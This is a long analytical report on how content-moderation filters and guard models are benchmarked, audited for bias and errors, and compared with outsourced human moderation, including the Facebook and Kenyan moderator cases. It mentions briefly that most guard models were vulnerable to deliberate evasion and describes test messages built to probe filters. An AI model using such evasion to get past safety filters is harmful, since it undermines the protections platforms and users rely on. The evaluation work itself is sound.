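Reflection labelled the responses in its benchmark by a majority vote of three language models, none of which had labelled Iris's training data. That reduces the risk that Iris scores well by repeating mistakes it learned from its training labels. However, Ovalle and colleagues report a comparison with human labellers only for the training data, not for the benchmark.

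### Which threshold, and which rivals?

Iris and DeepSeek nearly tied on requests, with F1 scores of 88.8% and 88.5%, but Iris caught far more violations (78.6% against 46.6%) when each could flag at most 5% of safe requests. The F1 scores come from the models' default settings, at which Iris caught slightly more harmful requests but also raised more false alarms. The F1 scores imply that Iris caught about 1,340 of the 1,479 harmful requests and DeepSeek about 1,291. Iris wrongly flagged 199 of the 1,716 safe requests, and DeepSeek 148.

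The 5% limit that Ovalle and colleagues set allows only 85 false alarms. To meet it, DeepSeek had to cut its false alarms from 148 to 85 or fewer, which also lost it 602 correct flags. A vendor could honestly advertise either a tie or a huge lead. To tell which is relevant, a buyer has to work out how many false alarms its own reviewers can handle.

Rivals' settings also affect the comparison. Reflection's main comparison ran the reasoning models at their highest effort, which often lowered their scores under the 5% limit. Qwen3.8-27B, the strongest rival on requests, caught 66.1% of the harmful ones at its highest effort and 70.6% at low effort. On responses, it improved from 39.5% to 57.2%. Iris still led comfortably at the lower setting, but its lead on requests shrank from more than twelve points to eight. The lower-effort results are in the paper's appendix.

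A filter that leads overall can also do worse than others in a particular category. Under the same limit, Iris caught 61.1% of requests about chemical weapons, while three other models each caught 65.6%. The difference is seven requests out of 157, so it may be due to chance, but a company that mainly worries about chemical weapons would still want to investigate it before buying.

The CoPE paper compared its model mainly with GPT-4o, which was already old when the paper came out in December 2025. OpenAI had used the newer gpt-5-thinking in its own tests that October. Comparisons like this age quickly because newer models come out during the months it takes to write a paper. On its 2026 page, Zentropi compared its second model, CoPE-B, with newer models. CoPE-B averaged 81% across seven subjects, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each averaged 78% and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 75%.

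CoPE-B's lead over GPT-5.4 comes mostly from toxicity, where CoPE-B scored 80% and GPT-5.4 scored 58%. GPT-5.4 equalled or beat CoPE-B on five of the other six subjects, and without toxicity their averages would be about the same. Zentropi's policy defined toxicity unusually narrowly, as rudeness towards other people in the conversation. GPT-5.4 caught every violation of that policy, but more than half of what it flagged was acceptable, as would happen if it applied the everyday meaning of the word.

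Zentropi may have won by including a strange policy, but the result is still valuable to a deployer with unusual rules, because following such rules is the reason to buy a policy-reading filter. For a deployer with ordinary rules on hate speech, the relevant scores on the same page are 91% for GPT-5.4 and 87% for CoPE-B.

OpenAI was unusually frank about its own filter, gpt-oss-safeguard. It says that well-trained dedicated classifiers can still outperform the model, and it suggests training one for more complex risks. It also reported that the smaller version got every label right for only 43.6% of items when judging content under several policies at once, compared with 52.2% for OpenAI's internal tool.

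That figure is low partly because the marking is strict. If a filter is right 90% of the time on each of seven policies, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all seven right only 48% of the time. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used, so nobody can convert 43.6% into a score for a single policy. If a rival scores higher on an easier measure, that doesn't show that gpt-oss-safeguard is less accurate.

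### When every filter scores 95%

Public benchmarks avoid some of these problems because the vendor publishing the comparison usually didn't write the questions, though its rivals sometimes did. Reflection's ten sets include one from OpenAI and one from the makers of Qwen, and Reflection tested models from both. But Ovalle and colleagues found that many models scored above 95% on several of the reduced public sets, and concluded that the sets were nearly saturated, meaning too easy to be useful for telling good filters apart.

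When accuracy scores approach 100%, mistakes in the labels matter as much as mistakes by the filters. If 3% of the labels are wrong, a filter that classifies every item correctly will score only 97%. A less accurate filter can score higher by making the same mistakes as the labellers.

Some sets also have the more basic flaw of containing no safe requests. All 239 requests in HarmBench's request set are harmful, so a filter that flagged everything would score 100%. Iris and GLM both scored 99.6% on the reduced version, but that score doesn't measure how often they would flag an innocent question.

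Vendors respond by building harder tests. Reflection's benchmark includes borderline requests, both harmful and harmless, and scores on these are much more spread out. But Reflection also wrote the policy and sells the approach that scored best, even if it gives the filter away. For now, a buyer often has to choose between a public test that's too easy and a hard one that a competing vendor designed. Independent tests can help, though few use the buyer's own rules.

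### Hidden quality and low prices

In a 1970 paper about used cars, *The Market for "Lemons"*, the economist George Akerlof described what can happen when buyers can't judge quality. Sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't, so buyers will pay only what an average car is worth. At that price, owners of good cars would rather keep them. The average car gets worse, buyers lower their offers, and more good cars leave the market.

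The same could happen with filters. Suppose a good filter is worth $1.00 per 1,000 messages to a platform and costs the vendor $0.80 to provide, while a poor one is worth $0.40 and costs $0.20. Half the vendors sell each kind, and all of them advertise 95% accuracy. A platform that can't tell them apart will pay at most $0.70, the average value. Vendors of good filters would lose at least $0.10 per 1,000 messages at that price, so they either leave or cut their quality. The platform ends up with a poor filter at $0.40 or less, although both it and the vendor would have gained from the sale of a good one at $0.90.

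Many of a filter's faults stay hidden after the purchase. Wrongful removals lead to complaints and appeals, so a deployer hears about some of them, but it hears about a missed violation only if someone reports it. A vendor can therefore keep customers happy with a filter that flags very little, and its low recall may go unnoticed for years.

Buyers seem to have trouble judging quality. ROOST reports that safety practitioners in its community keep raising the lack of reliable benchmarks for comparing models. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* also notes that there's no common standard. That comparison was made in partnership with the chip company NVIDIA, which also makes guard models. These reports don't establish whether the difficulty has driven good vendors out, and low prices aren't evidence that it has, since the cost of running these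 models has also fallen.

Several things work against Akerlof's spiral. Iris, Shieldstral, CoPE and gpt-oss-safeguard are all open-weight models, so a deployer can test them without permission. Vendors of moderation APIs offer free trials. A vendor could also guarantee a minimum recall on a sample that the customer chooses and refund part of the bill if the filter falls short. A vendor with a poor filter couldn't afford to offer this guarantee, so it would be better evidence of quality than an advertised score. Legal penalties for false claims would have a similar effect if regulators enforced them.

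All of this depends on some buyers testing. The forum with 20,000 messages a day in the earlier example would pay Hive about $3,650 a year, and a careful test could cost a large part of that. A small deployer may reasonably skip the test and buy the cheapest filter with a respectable score.

### What a buyer's own test should contain

The deployer should write its policy first and give the same text to every filter that accepts a custom policy. For a fixed-policy filter, the deployer should decide in advance which of the vendor's categories count as violations.

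It then needs examples from its own platform. Majumdar and colleagues used four samples of 1,000 Bluesky posts each, and a deployer could copy the design:

- Random posts give the base rate and a realistic precision.
- Posts that the current system flagged show how often it's right.
- Unflagged posts that closely resemble flagged ones are a good place to look for misses. On Bluesky, 34.6% of these were violations, compared with 2.7% of random posts.
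- Posts from trustworthy accounts, such as news outlets and universities, show whether a filter blocks obviously acceptable content.

The last sample is too easy to be the only test. Majumdar and colleagues compared four general-purpose models, and none of them flagged any of those posts. On random posts, however, the models' precision and recall imply false-positive rates of roughly 1.5% to 3.6%.

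Two people should label each item without seeing any filter's output, and a third should settle disagreements. When Majumdar and colleagues did this, agreement between the first two labellers was 0.81, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If the deployer's own staff agree much less than that, they should fix the policy before attributing errors to a filter.

The random sample has to be larger than most people expect. If a sample contains 27 violations and a filter catches 25 of them, its measured recall is 93%, but its true recall could plausibly be from 77% to 98%. At Bluesky's base rate, a sample with 200 violations would need about 7,400 random posts, and labelling each post twice at ten cents a label would cost about $1,500. The deployer should divide the work among several people, since DoorDash found that its labellers lost concentration after about 1,000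 examples.

A cheaper method is to measure recall and the false-positive rate on samples with more violations than usual, then calculate precision from those rates and the real base rate. This works only if the violations in the samples are as hard to spot as ordinary ones and the acceptable posts are typical of the platform's traffic.

The deployer should hold every filter to the same limit on false alarms, set by what the reviewers can handle. It should choose thresholds and refine the policy's wording on one half of the examples, then measure results on the other half. Zentropi sensibly advises customers to refine their policies against a labelled set, but a score on that same set will then overstate accuracy. The deployer should also count an unusable answer as a mistake, as Reflection did, and record the price and the response time.

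Vendors should break down results by category and language. In *Shieldstral*, Mistral's filter scored 91.4% on English prompts, against 87.7% for gpt-oss-safeguard, but only 55.5% on Indonesian ones, against 78.5%. A platform whose users write mostly in Indonesian couldn't judge the filter from an average across languages. Categories can differ just as much in difficulty. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, precision was 83.7% overall but 75.5% for the labels that human moderators assign.

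The comparison should include the deployer's current filter, a cheap general-purpose model given the same policy, and the scores for flagging everything and for flagging nothing. A few dozen pairs of policies that require different answers for the same message would test steerability.

The deployer should keep the labelled examples private so that no vendor can train on them, and add new ones as its users and rules change. It will need them again whenever the filter changes. For example, Zentropi warns that CoPE-B tends to be more confident than its predecessor, so a customer who upgrades and keeps the old thresholds may get quite different decisions from the same policy.

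## What independent tests have found

A test of filters is independent if the people who run it have no stake in which filter wins. People have a stake if they work for a vendor, take its money, or build a rival filter. Several of the steerability tests described earlier fail this standard because their designers entered their own filters. The source of the reference labels also matters, because an outsider who uses a vendor's labels is partly measuring agreement with that vendor.

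Majumdar and colleagues, who work at research institutes and a university in Germany and France, tested filters on Bluesky posts they had labelled themselves. They list no vendor funding. The main audits of commercial moderation APIs come from German universities and research institutes. *Watching the Watchers* (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, 2024) tested four products, and *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), by Chance and Chang of the University of California, Los Angeles, examined how filters treat reclaimed slurs.

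Two other groups have ties to the industry. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 guard models. Two of the researchers work at the vendor Virtue AI, which helped fund the study but made none of the models tested. Mozilla.ai, which tested filters in English and Farsi, publishes software for connecting an application to different filters. It benefits if companies compare filters and switch between them, but it has no obvious reason to favour a particular one.

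Independent testers can still make mistakes, and some of these did.

### Bluesky's missed posts

ModerationBench, Majumdar and colleagues' test set, contains 4,000 posts in the four samples described earlier. Bluesky's own moderation combines Hive's filter with human moderators. On the random posts, it had perfect precision but only 12% recall, for an F1 of 22%. The best general-purpose model, Gemini 3.5, had an F1 of 60% when given Bluesky's policy.

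These percentages are based on very few posts. The researchers judged 27 of the 1,000 random posts to be violations, and the published scores are consistent with a comparison of only 988 posts, 24 of them violations. The table shows the counts those scores imply.

| Filter | Policy | Violations caught (of 24) | Acceptable posts flagged | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bluesky's own moderation | Bluesky's | 3 | 0 | 22% |
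| Gemini 3.5 | Bluesky's | 16 | 13 | 60% |
| Gemma 4 | Bluesky's | 16 | 22 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 | Bluesky's | 14 | 31 | 41% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Bluesky's | 20 | 46 | 44% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Bluesky's | 12 | 62 | 24% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Its own | 10 | 104 | 14% |
| Shieldstral | Bluesky's | 23 | 315 | 13% |

The gap between catching 3 of 24 violations and catching 16 is too large to be chance. A filter that catches 3 could plausibly have a true recall of 3% to 32%, while the range for one that catches 16 is 45% to 84%. But Gemini's lead over Gemma depends on nine false alarms, and testing another thousand posts could easily reverse it.

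The 12% is probably too low. Elsewhere in the paper, Majumdar and colleagues report that Bluesky had labelled six, or 0.6%, of the random posts, but only three of them appear in the comparison. If all six were violations, Bluesky caught 6 of 27, or 22%, which matches the recall reported in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, by an overlapping team. Apparently 12 posts dropped out before the comparison, including three violations that Bluesky had caught. With those three included, Bluesky's F1 would be 36%, still well below Gemini's 60%.

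The labels are uncertain as well. The two researchers who labelled the random posts initially disagreed on 31 of them, more than the number they finally counted as violations. They settled 21 by discussion, and a third researcher decided the other ten. They had run a pilot of 100 posts and written rules for hard cases, but they weren't professional moderators and judged each post without the conversation around it. A reply that looks rude on its own may be a joke between friends. Bluesky also allows adult content that carries a suitable label. The researchers ignored platform metadata, so the posts they counted as missed may include some that their authors had already labelled.

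For each of 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled, researchers searched 40 million others for the most similar post without a label. They judged 34.6% of these near-matches to be violations, so Bluesky often labels one post and leaves a very similar one alone. The share of all violations that Bluesky misses can't be inferred from this figure, because the researchers were looking where misses were likely. Gemini caught 87% of the violations in this sample, with a precision of 80%.

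Using such a model on all of Bluesky's posts with images or video would be expensive but not unreasonable. Labelling the 4,000 posts with Gemini cost up to $49, or about 1.2 cents each. At that price, labelling the half a million such posts Bluesky gets each day would cost around $2.2 million a year. Gemma, which Bluesky could run on its own computers, processed 49 posts a minute with the full policy, so seven copies could handle the average load, but not the busiest hours.

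The researchers also replaced the written policy with past decisions, giving each model ten typical posts per label. Gemini did about as well, at 2.7 times the cost. Gemma caught 22 of the 24 violations instead of 16, but its false alarms rose from 22 to 48 and it ran more than six times slower. The examples used Bluesky's own labels, and the researchers considered about one in six of those labels wrong, so a deployer that tries this should check the examples first.

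### Filters trained for safety

Llama Guard, which Meta makes specifically for safety work, did much worse than its base model, Llama 4 Scout. Llama Guard reached 14% using its own taxonomy, while Scout reached 44% using Bluesky's. The different policies explain part of the gap, but Llama Guard still reached only 24% with Bluesky's policy.

A larger sample gave the same result. Of the posts that Bluesky had labelled and the researchers agreed were violations, Llama Guard caught 61% with Bluesky's policy, and Scout caught 96%. Their precision was similar, at 92% for Llama Guard and 87% for Scout.

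Majumdar and colleagues blame training on a fixed taxonomy, and the steerability tests described earlier support that explanation. But Llama Guard 4 is also a much smaller model than Scout, and Meta designed it to check conversations with AI systems, not social media posts. The comparison can't separate these causes. It is still a good reason not to assume that a model called a "guard" will work well as a forum filter.

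Shieldstral caught nearly every violation in the random posts but also flagged a third of the acceptable ones. A higher threshold or a yes/no question in place of the long policy might have helped. The general-purpose Mistral model in the same test caught two fewer violations but raised 75 false alarms, compared with Shieldstral's 315.

These results seem to conflict with Reflection's finding that its specialised filter, Iris, did far better than general-purpose models under a strict limit on false alarms. Both could be right because Reflection tested conversations with AI systems under the policy Iris had learned, while Majumdar and colleagues tested posts under a policy that was new to Llama Guard.

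### Nineteen guard models in eight subjects

Kang and colleagues tested whether a filter that works in one subject also works in others. They collected more than 150 real policies from sources such as social networks, bar associations and financial regulators, and used GPT-4o to turn them into over 1,000 rules. Language models with few safety restrictions then wrote messages that broke each rule, and a model rewrote each message with as few changes as possible to make it acceptable. For example, a request for help with laundering money might become a question about how banks detect it. The test is demanding because a filter that reacts only to the subject will treat both versions the same way.

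Here are the F1 scores of six of the filters in five areas:

| Filter | Social media messages | Finance | Education | Writing code | Cybersecurity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLM Guard, using GPT-4o | 76.8% | 85.9% | 62.9% | 49.0% | 83.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 71.1% | 90.4% | 80.0% | 63.8% | 85.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 62.1% | 58.5% | 33.5% | 39.0% | 83.5% |
| Bedrock Guardrails (AWS) | 39.1% | 64.1% | 56.7% | 44.3% | 80.2% |
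| Omni-Moderation (OpenAI) | 22.0% | 16.6% | 6.7% | 0.3% | 59.1% |
| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 20.2% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 0.3% | 3.3% |

About half the messages were violations, so a filter that flagged everything would score around 67%. In code writing, all 19 models scored below that, with the best at 64.0%.

Microsoft's score of zero in finance isn't surprising, because its filter's four standard categories don't cover financial crime. A bank that relied on those defaults would have essentially no protection against requests for help with fraud. The filter caught only 12.7% of violations in social media messages, which is harder to excuse, although social media rules also cover many harms outside the four categories.

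Kang and colleagues also conclude that bigger filters aren't always better, partly because the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 had an average F1 of 48.5%, while the 8-billion-parameter version had 42.3%. But the smaller model's precision and recall were roughly 50% in every subject, which is what a coin toss would achieve on this test. It scored higher only because guessing lowers F1 less than flagging too little does.

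Newer versions of Llama Guard cover more kinds of harm. On rules from Instagram, the series' average F1 rose from 29% for the first version to 61% for the fourth, and its score for misinformation rose from 5% to 69%. The score for hate speech peaked at 78% with the third version and fell to 73% with the fourth, so a customer that mainly cares about hate speech might have got slightly worse results by upgrading.

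The main weakness of this test is its labels. It counts a message as a violation if a model was instructed to write one, but models don't always follow instructions. The policies also come mostly from Western institutions and global platforms. The large differences between subjects are probably real, but a lead of two or three points means little. Kang and colleagues also found that most of the guard models were vulnerable to deliberate evasion.

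*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared the verdicts of three guard models on the same sentences, a test that needs no reference labels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard scored 0.60, but Llama Guard's agreement with them was only 0.34 and 0.30. A deployer that replaces one of these models with another should expect many different decisions, whichever model is more accurate.

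### Whose speech gets flagged

A filter can work well for some people and badly for others, which an average score may not show. The 2025 audit by Hartmann and colleagues is the largest test of this on commercial products. Between March and August 2024, they sent about five million requests to moderation APIs from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that makes Perspective API. They used four existing sets of English texts, each about half hateful and half acceptable.

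All five products had trouble with implicit hate speech, which demeans a group without slurs or threats. One example is the claim, made without naming a race, that people are worth less the more melanin they have in their skin. On a set of real posts with many such messages, Perspective missed 55% of the hateful posts, OpenAI 53%, Microsoft 42%, Amazon 25% and Google 22%. Google missed the fewest, but it also flagged half of the acceptable posts.

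Some of these failures came from where the threshold was set. On a set of machine-written texts containing implicit hate, Perspective missed 75% of the hateful texts but wrongly flagged only 1% of the acceptable ones. Yet it scored a randomly chosen hateful text higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one about 83% of the time. A deployer could have caught many more hateful texts by lowering the threshold, if it had known to.

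OpenAI's result on that set is unreliable. The 2025 paper reports that OpenAI missed 33.2% of hateful texts and wrongly flagged 5.6% of acceptable ones. Those rates would mean an accuracy of about 81%, but the paper gives 70.3%. The 2024 paper by Hartmann and colleagues reports different error rates for the same set, 56.0% and 33.2%, which don't match an accuracy of 70.3% either.

The products also flagged too much acceptable speech about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ people. In the worst case, Google's API flagged 385 of 400 machine-written texts about Jewish people, although only half of the 400 were hateful. In the 2024 paper, Hartmann and colleagues wrote that they couldn't entirely rule out an error of their own as the cause of Google's over-flagging, but it persisted when they changed which of Google's categories they used.

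To test whether the words themselves were responsible, the team replaced the name of a minority group with that of a majority group and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. The word "gay" raised the score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 0.7, that would cause a harmless sentence scoring 0.5 to be flagged as a violation. Words for women and Black people raised the score much less, and words for Latino people often lowered it.

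Skewed training data is a likely reason that filters flag harmless mentions of minorities. In one of the test sets, 85% of the sentences with a neutral word for a minority were hateful, so a filter trained on similar data could learn to treat the word itself as a sign of hate. Filters also missed hate against disabled, Asian and Latino people more often, possibly because the training data contained too few examples of it.

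Two of the researchers then read 928 texts that the products had wrongly flagged and 1,086 that they had missed. Depending on the product, 6% to 27% of the false alarms were neutral sentences that mentioned a group, and 6% to 9% were counter-speech, in which someone argues against hate. Dialects such as African-American English accounted for 1% to 7%, and reclaimed words for up to 10%. These are shares of each product's mistakes, so they don't measure how often dialect speakers are flagged. The readers also judged that up to 13% of a product's false alarms were hateful after all, meaning the reference labels were wrong.

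The audits are now partly out of date. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day. OpenAI now offers Omni-Moderation, and Microsoft has replaced the audited Content Moderator with Azure Content Safety as its main filter. Amazon doesn't disclose which version of its model was running during the audit, so outsiders can't tell how much of its result still applies.

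The problem remains, although some of the products have been discontinued. Chance and Chang tested four moderation systems, including Omni-Moderation and Llama Guard 3, and four general-purpose models on 300 posts. Each post contained one of three slurs, and at least five members of the relevant community had judged whether its use was reclaimed or derogatory. No system reliably agreed with them, and all did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities. The systems built for moderation performed about as well as the general-purpose models.

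Chance and Chang also added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt, which changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. A forum that writes "reclaimed slurs are allowed" into its policy should therefore test whether the rule changes its filter's decisions.

The test was somewhat unfair to the filters. The annotators were asked to suppose that the author belonged to the group, which a filter given only the text may be unable to tell. That missing context doesn't help a user whose post is removed, however. Chance and Chang also counted any "unsafe" verdict from Llama Guard as a judgment that the slur was derogatory, although the verdict could have been based on something else in the post. They describe Omni-Moderation as returning only scores in one place and as writing explanations in another, so its result deserves less weight.

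### The same policy in two languages

Most of this evidence comes from English. Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* (2026) tested what happens when the text or the policy is in Farsi. Three AI models answered 30 questions that asylum seekers or officials might ask, each posed in both English and Farsi, which gave 180 answers. Three policy-reading filters then judged every answer twice, once under an English policy and once under a Farsi translation.

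The policy's language often affected the verdict, though it shouldn't have. One filter, Glider, changed its score by at least two points, on a scale from 0 to 4, for 78 of the 180 answers (43%), while FlowJudge changed its score that much for only three. GPT-5-nano, which gave only a pass or a fail, changed its verdict on about 27 (15%).

FlowJudge may have been consistent only because it gave nearly every answer a high score. A Farsi-speaking researcher gave Mistral Small's English answers an average of 4.10 out of 5 and its Farsi answers 3.55. Under the English policy, FlowJudge gave the English answers 4.20 and the Farsi answers 4.65, reversing the researcher's ranking. A chatbot operator relying on FlowJudge's scores would have believed that Farsi users were getting better service than English users.

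Glider also criticised answers for names and terms that weren't in them, more often when Farsi was involved. Avoiding other mistakes would take knowledge that a filter can't get from the text. For example, advice to contact one's embassy is harmless for a tourist but could expose a political refugee to persecution.

The study is small, and one of its authors rated the answers with nobody else checking the ratings. Glider and FlowJudge each ran only once, so some of the changes may be random. Still, a 43% rate of large changes is worrying enough that a deployer should test every language its users write in. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) applies a similar policy-based approach to ten African languages.

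Mozilla.ai has since looked at whether web search helps. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes a conference session in which 35 participants compared filters with and without search tools. The verdicts agreed 90% of the time, but this doesn't establish that search makes little difference. GPT-5 Nano used its tools only 0.2 times per run on average, so in most of its runs neither filter searched. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched every time. In one case, a filter with search caught a factual error that the filter without it had missed.

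### Where the tests agree, and what none of them measures

Despite their different methods, the tests suggest that filters depend heavily on alarming words. Hartmann and colleagues found that the five products wrongly flagged 41% to 77% of the acceptable messages in a set of short, explicit ones, yet most of the products missed a large share of the hate that used no slurs. Kang and colleagues found an average precision of 70% and an average recall of 48% on social media content. The same filter may wrongly flag a quoted slur and miss a polite insult, so a deployer can't describe it simply as strict or lenient.

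None of the tests measured harm. The benefit of catching 16 violations instead of 3 depends on how many people would have seen the other 13 and how those posts would have affected them. DoorDash's before-and-after count of abusive incidents comes closer to measuring harm, but it isn't independent. A forum could get better evidence by turning on a new filter in a random half of its channels and asking users in both halves how much abuse they had seen.

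The tests also provide little evidence of how a filter performs under a customer's private policy. Even the Bluesky study used a reconstructed policy, so it may have counted as mistakes some decisions that were correct under the moderators' actual instructions. The other studies used public policies, policies written for the test, or existing labels.

No one tested the whole process from filter to appeal. Outsiders would need a platform's thresholds, review decisions and appeal results to do this. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms but not from separate vendors such as Jigsaw.

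## What the outsourcing of human moderators shows

Platforms have hired outside firms to moderate content since about 2010. Human moderators therefore provide far more evidence than filters do about what happens when one company writes the rules and another applies them. Most of this evidence concerns Facebook, and much of it comes from former moderators.

### How Facebook came to buy judgments

In 2009 Facebook's moderators were a team of 12 people with a single page of rules. *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020), a report for New York University's Stern business school, describes how the rules and the workforce grew. Dave Willner, a member of that team who much later co-wrote CoPE, expanded the page into a 15,000-word document that people without legal training could apply consistently. By 2010 the team couldn't keep up with users' reports. Facebook turned to outsourcing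 firms because they were cheaper and more flexible. It had about 1,000 moderators in 2013 and 15,000 in 2020, most of them employed by other companies.

Facebook's in-house policy team of more than 100 employees wrote guidelines that left moderators as little discretion as possible. Firms such as Accenture, Genpact and CPL hired people to apply them at more than 20 sites. Christopher Gray, who joined CPL in Dublin in 2017, remembers a target of 30 to 60 seconds per item, or 600 to 800 items a shift. Facebook told Barrett that its contractors didn't enforce quotas.

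Auditors then re-checked some of the decisions, and Facebook generally set a goal of 98% accuracy. If a moderator removed the right post but picked the wrong reason from a long menu, the decision counted as an error. Gray once deleted a picture of a limp baby with an adult's foot on its chest because he thought the baby was dead. The auditor saw too little evidence of death and marked the decision wrong, and the picture went back up. Moderators could dispute these marks, and Clifford Jeudy, who worked for Cognizant in Tampa, estimates that he won about two-thirds of his disputes. Gray says CPL told him it was letting him go because his accuracy score had slipped to the mid-90s.

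A gap of two or three points can easily be due to chance. If auditors check 100 decisions by someone whose true accuracy is 98%, the score will be 96% or lower about one time in seven. The scores may also have been a poor measure of what Facebook considered correct. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2018 that moderators made the wrong call in more than one case in ten. Either the sites were missing their goal by a wide margin, or their auditors were approving many decisions that Facebook thought were wrong.

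Gray started on €12.98 an hour, about $14, and Jeudy earned about $16. Some moderators in Hyderabad, India, started on $3,300 a year, or roughly $1.60 an hour for a 40-hour week. Moderators watched videos of murders, child abuse and animal torture, and some of the worst reappeared hundreds of times as users uploaded new copies. In May 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a claim by American moderators over psychological harm, without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement covered more than 10,000 people, so the average was under $5,200 before lawyers' fees, although moderators who could prove serious harm could receive up to $50,000.

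### What the contracts kept out of view

Facebook wouldn't let Barrett visit a site or tell him what share of its moderators it outsourced, how quickly they left, or what its audits of the outsourcing firms had found. When Accenture asked moderators to sign a form acknowledging that the work could lead to post-traumatic stress disorder, Facebook's vice president for outsourcing said he didn't think he could comment on what Accenture was doing.

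Sarah Roberts, who studies moderation at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Barrett that outsourcing gives the platforms "plausible deniability". Foxglove (2021), a British campaign group that supports moderators' lawsuits, makes a similar accusation about Accenture's work for Facebook. Outsourced moderators also did not get Facebook's benefits. Facebook's own employees had insurance that covered mental health therapy, but according to Gray's lawsuit, CPL's policy specifically excluded it.

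### The argument for employing moderators directly

Barrett recommends that platforms hire moderators as employees, double their number and give them proper medical care. Facebook outsourced the work because it needed moderators who between them were fluent in dozens of languages, worked around the clock and could be moved quickly to a crisis such as the unrest in Hong Kong. Barrett replies that employees in Facebook's offices around the world could provide the same coverage.

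Facebook could have afforded to employ its moderators directly. If 30,000 moderators cost $60,000 each (an assumption), the bill would have been $1.8 billion a year, about a tenth of Facebook's 2019 profit, before subtracting what it was already paying the outsourcing firms. Outsourcing hadn't solved the language problem either. Moderators understood a little over 50 languages, while Facebook supported more than 100. During the ethnic cleansing of Rohingya Muslims in Myanmar, Facebook had only a few Burmese-speaking moderators, all outsourced and based outside the country. Flexibility is a stronger argument for outsourcing, since a company can't hire hundreds of employees for one crisis and dismiss them afterward without much of the harm Barrett wants to prevent.

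Barrett accepts that the psychological harm comes from the material and would affect employees too, but he argues that outsourced moderators get worse care and make worse decisions. The evidence for this comes largely from former moderators, some of whom were suing or thinking of suing, so it establishes that bad sites existed but not how common they were. Barrett has since filed an affidavit in a Kenyan case against Facebook at the request of the plaintiffs' lawyers, as he discloses in *It's Past Time to Take Social Media Content Moderation In-House*.

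Valera Zaicev, who moderated posts from the former Soviet republics for CPL, probably gives the most informative account. In his first year he worked in Facebook's Dublin building, handled 60 to 80 difficult items a day, and could ask Facebook's regional experts about them. CPL then moved him to its own building two miles away, where his daily target rose to 350 and his supervisors didn't know the slurs or the banned organisations. CPL employed him in both places. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that time and access to the people who write the rules matter more than which company employs the moderator.

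### The Kenyan cases

Facebook announced its first review centre in sub-Saharan Africa in 2019. Sama, a Californian outsourcing firm, ran the centre in Nairobi. Four lawsuits against Meta, Facebook's parent company, have followed.

| Filed | Who is suing | Whom | Main allegations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2022 | Daniel Motaung, a former moderator | Meta and Sama | Human trafficking, poor conditions, union busting |
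| December 2022 | Two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan rights group | Meta | Facebook amplified hatred during the war in Tigray |
| March 2023 | 43 former moderators, later about 185 | Meta, Sama and Majorel | Unfair dismissal and blacklisting |
| 2026 | 30 former workers | Meta and Sama | Abusive conditions and unlawful secrecy agreements |

The moderators in the dismissal case say they earned about $2.20 an hour while counterparts in Europe and the United States earned $18 to $20 (Muthoni, 2026, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). One says he watched militants make five men dig their own graves and then kill them on his first day at work. The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean* reports that at least 40 moderators in the case were misusing alcohol, drugs or medication to cope. Meta, Sama and Majorel deny the claims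 and say professionals were looking after moderators' mental health.

Meta argued in the first three cases that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it was not registered in Kenya. In the moderators' cases, it also denied being their employer. Nothias, a researcher at New York University, writes that the Employment and Labour Relations Court refused in February 2023 to remove Meta from Motaung's case, partly because Meta offers its products in Kenya and earns advertising revenue there.

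The dismissal case began after Sama closed the moderation centre. In January 2023 Sama told 260 moderators they would lose their jobs, according to Foxglove figures reported by MyJoyOnline. Majorel, a Luxembourg-based firm, took over the contract, and the moderators allege that Meta told it not to hire them. At a preliminary stage, a judge called Meta their "true employer", partly because they had used Facebook's software to review content. In June 2023 the court issued interim orders requiring Sama to keep paying the moderators and Facebook to provide psychiatric and psychological care. The two sides tried mediation that August, but it failed, and in December the court declined to hold Meta in contempt.

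The Court of Appeal rejected Meta's appeals in both cases in September 2024. The moderators can therefore sue Meta in Kenya, but that doesn't mean Meta is liable. The judges didn't decide the main dispute over the dismissals, according to TechCabal's *Meta's ex-content moderators seek $1.6 billion in compensation in Kenya*. The labour court was due to rule in both cases on February 12, 2026, but postponed the rulings (allAfrica's *Kenya*, 2026). In November, Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (2026) still treated Meta's responsibility for the moderators' welfare as an open question. The Oversight Lab, a human rights group, was then calling for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing firms.

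The size of the moderators' claim is uncertain. The Associated Press' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* says the dismissed moderators want $1.6 billion, but Nothias says the Ethiopian petitioners want a fund of 1.6 billion for victims of hate speech.

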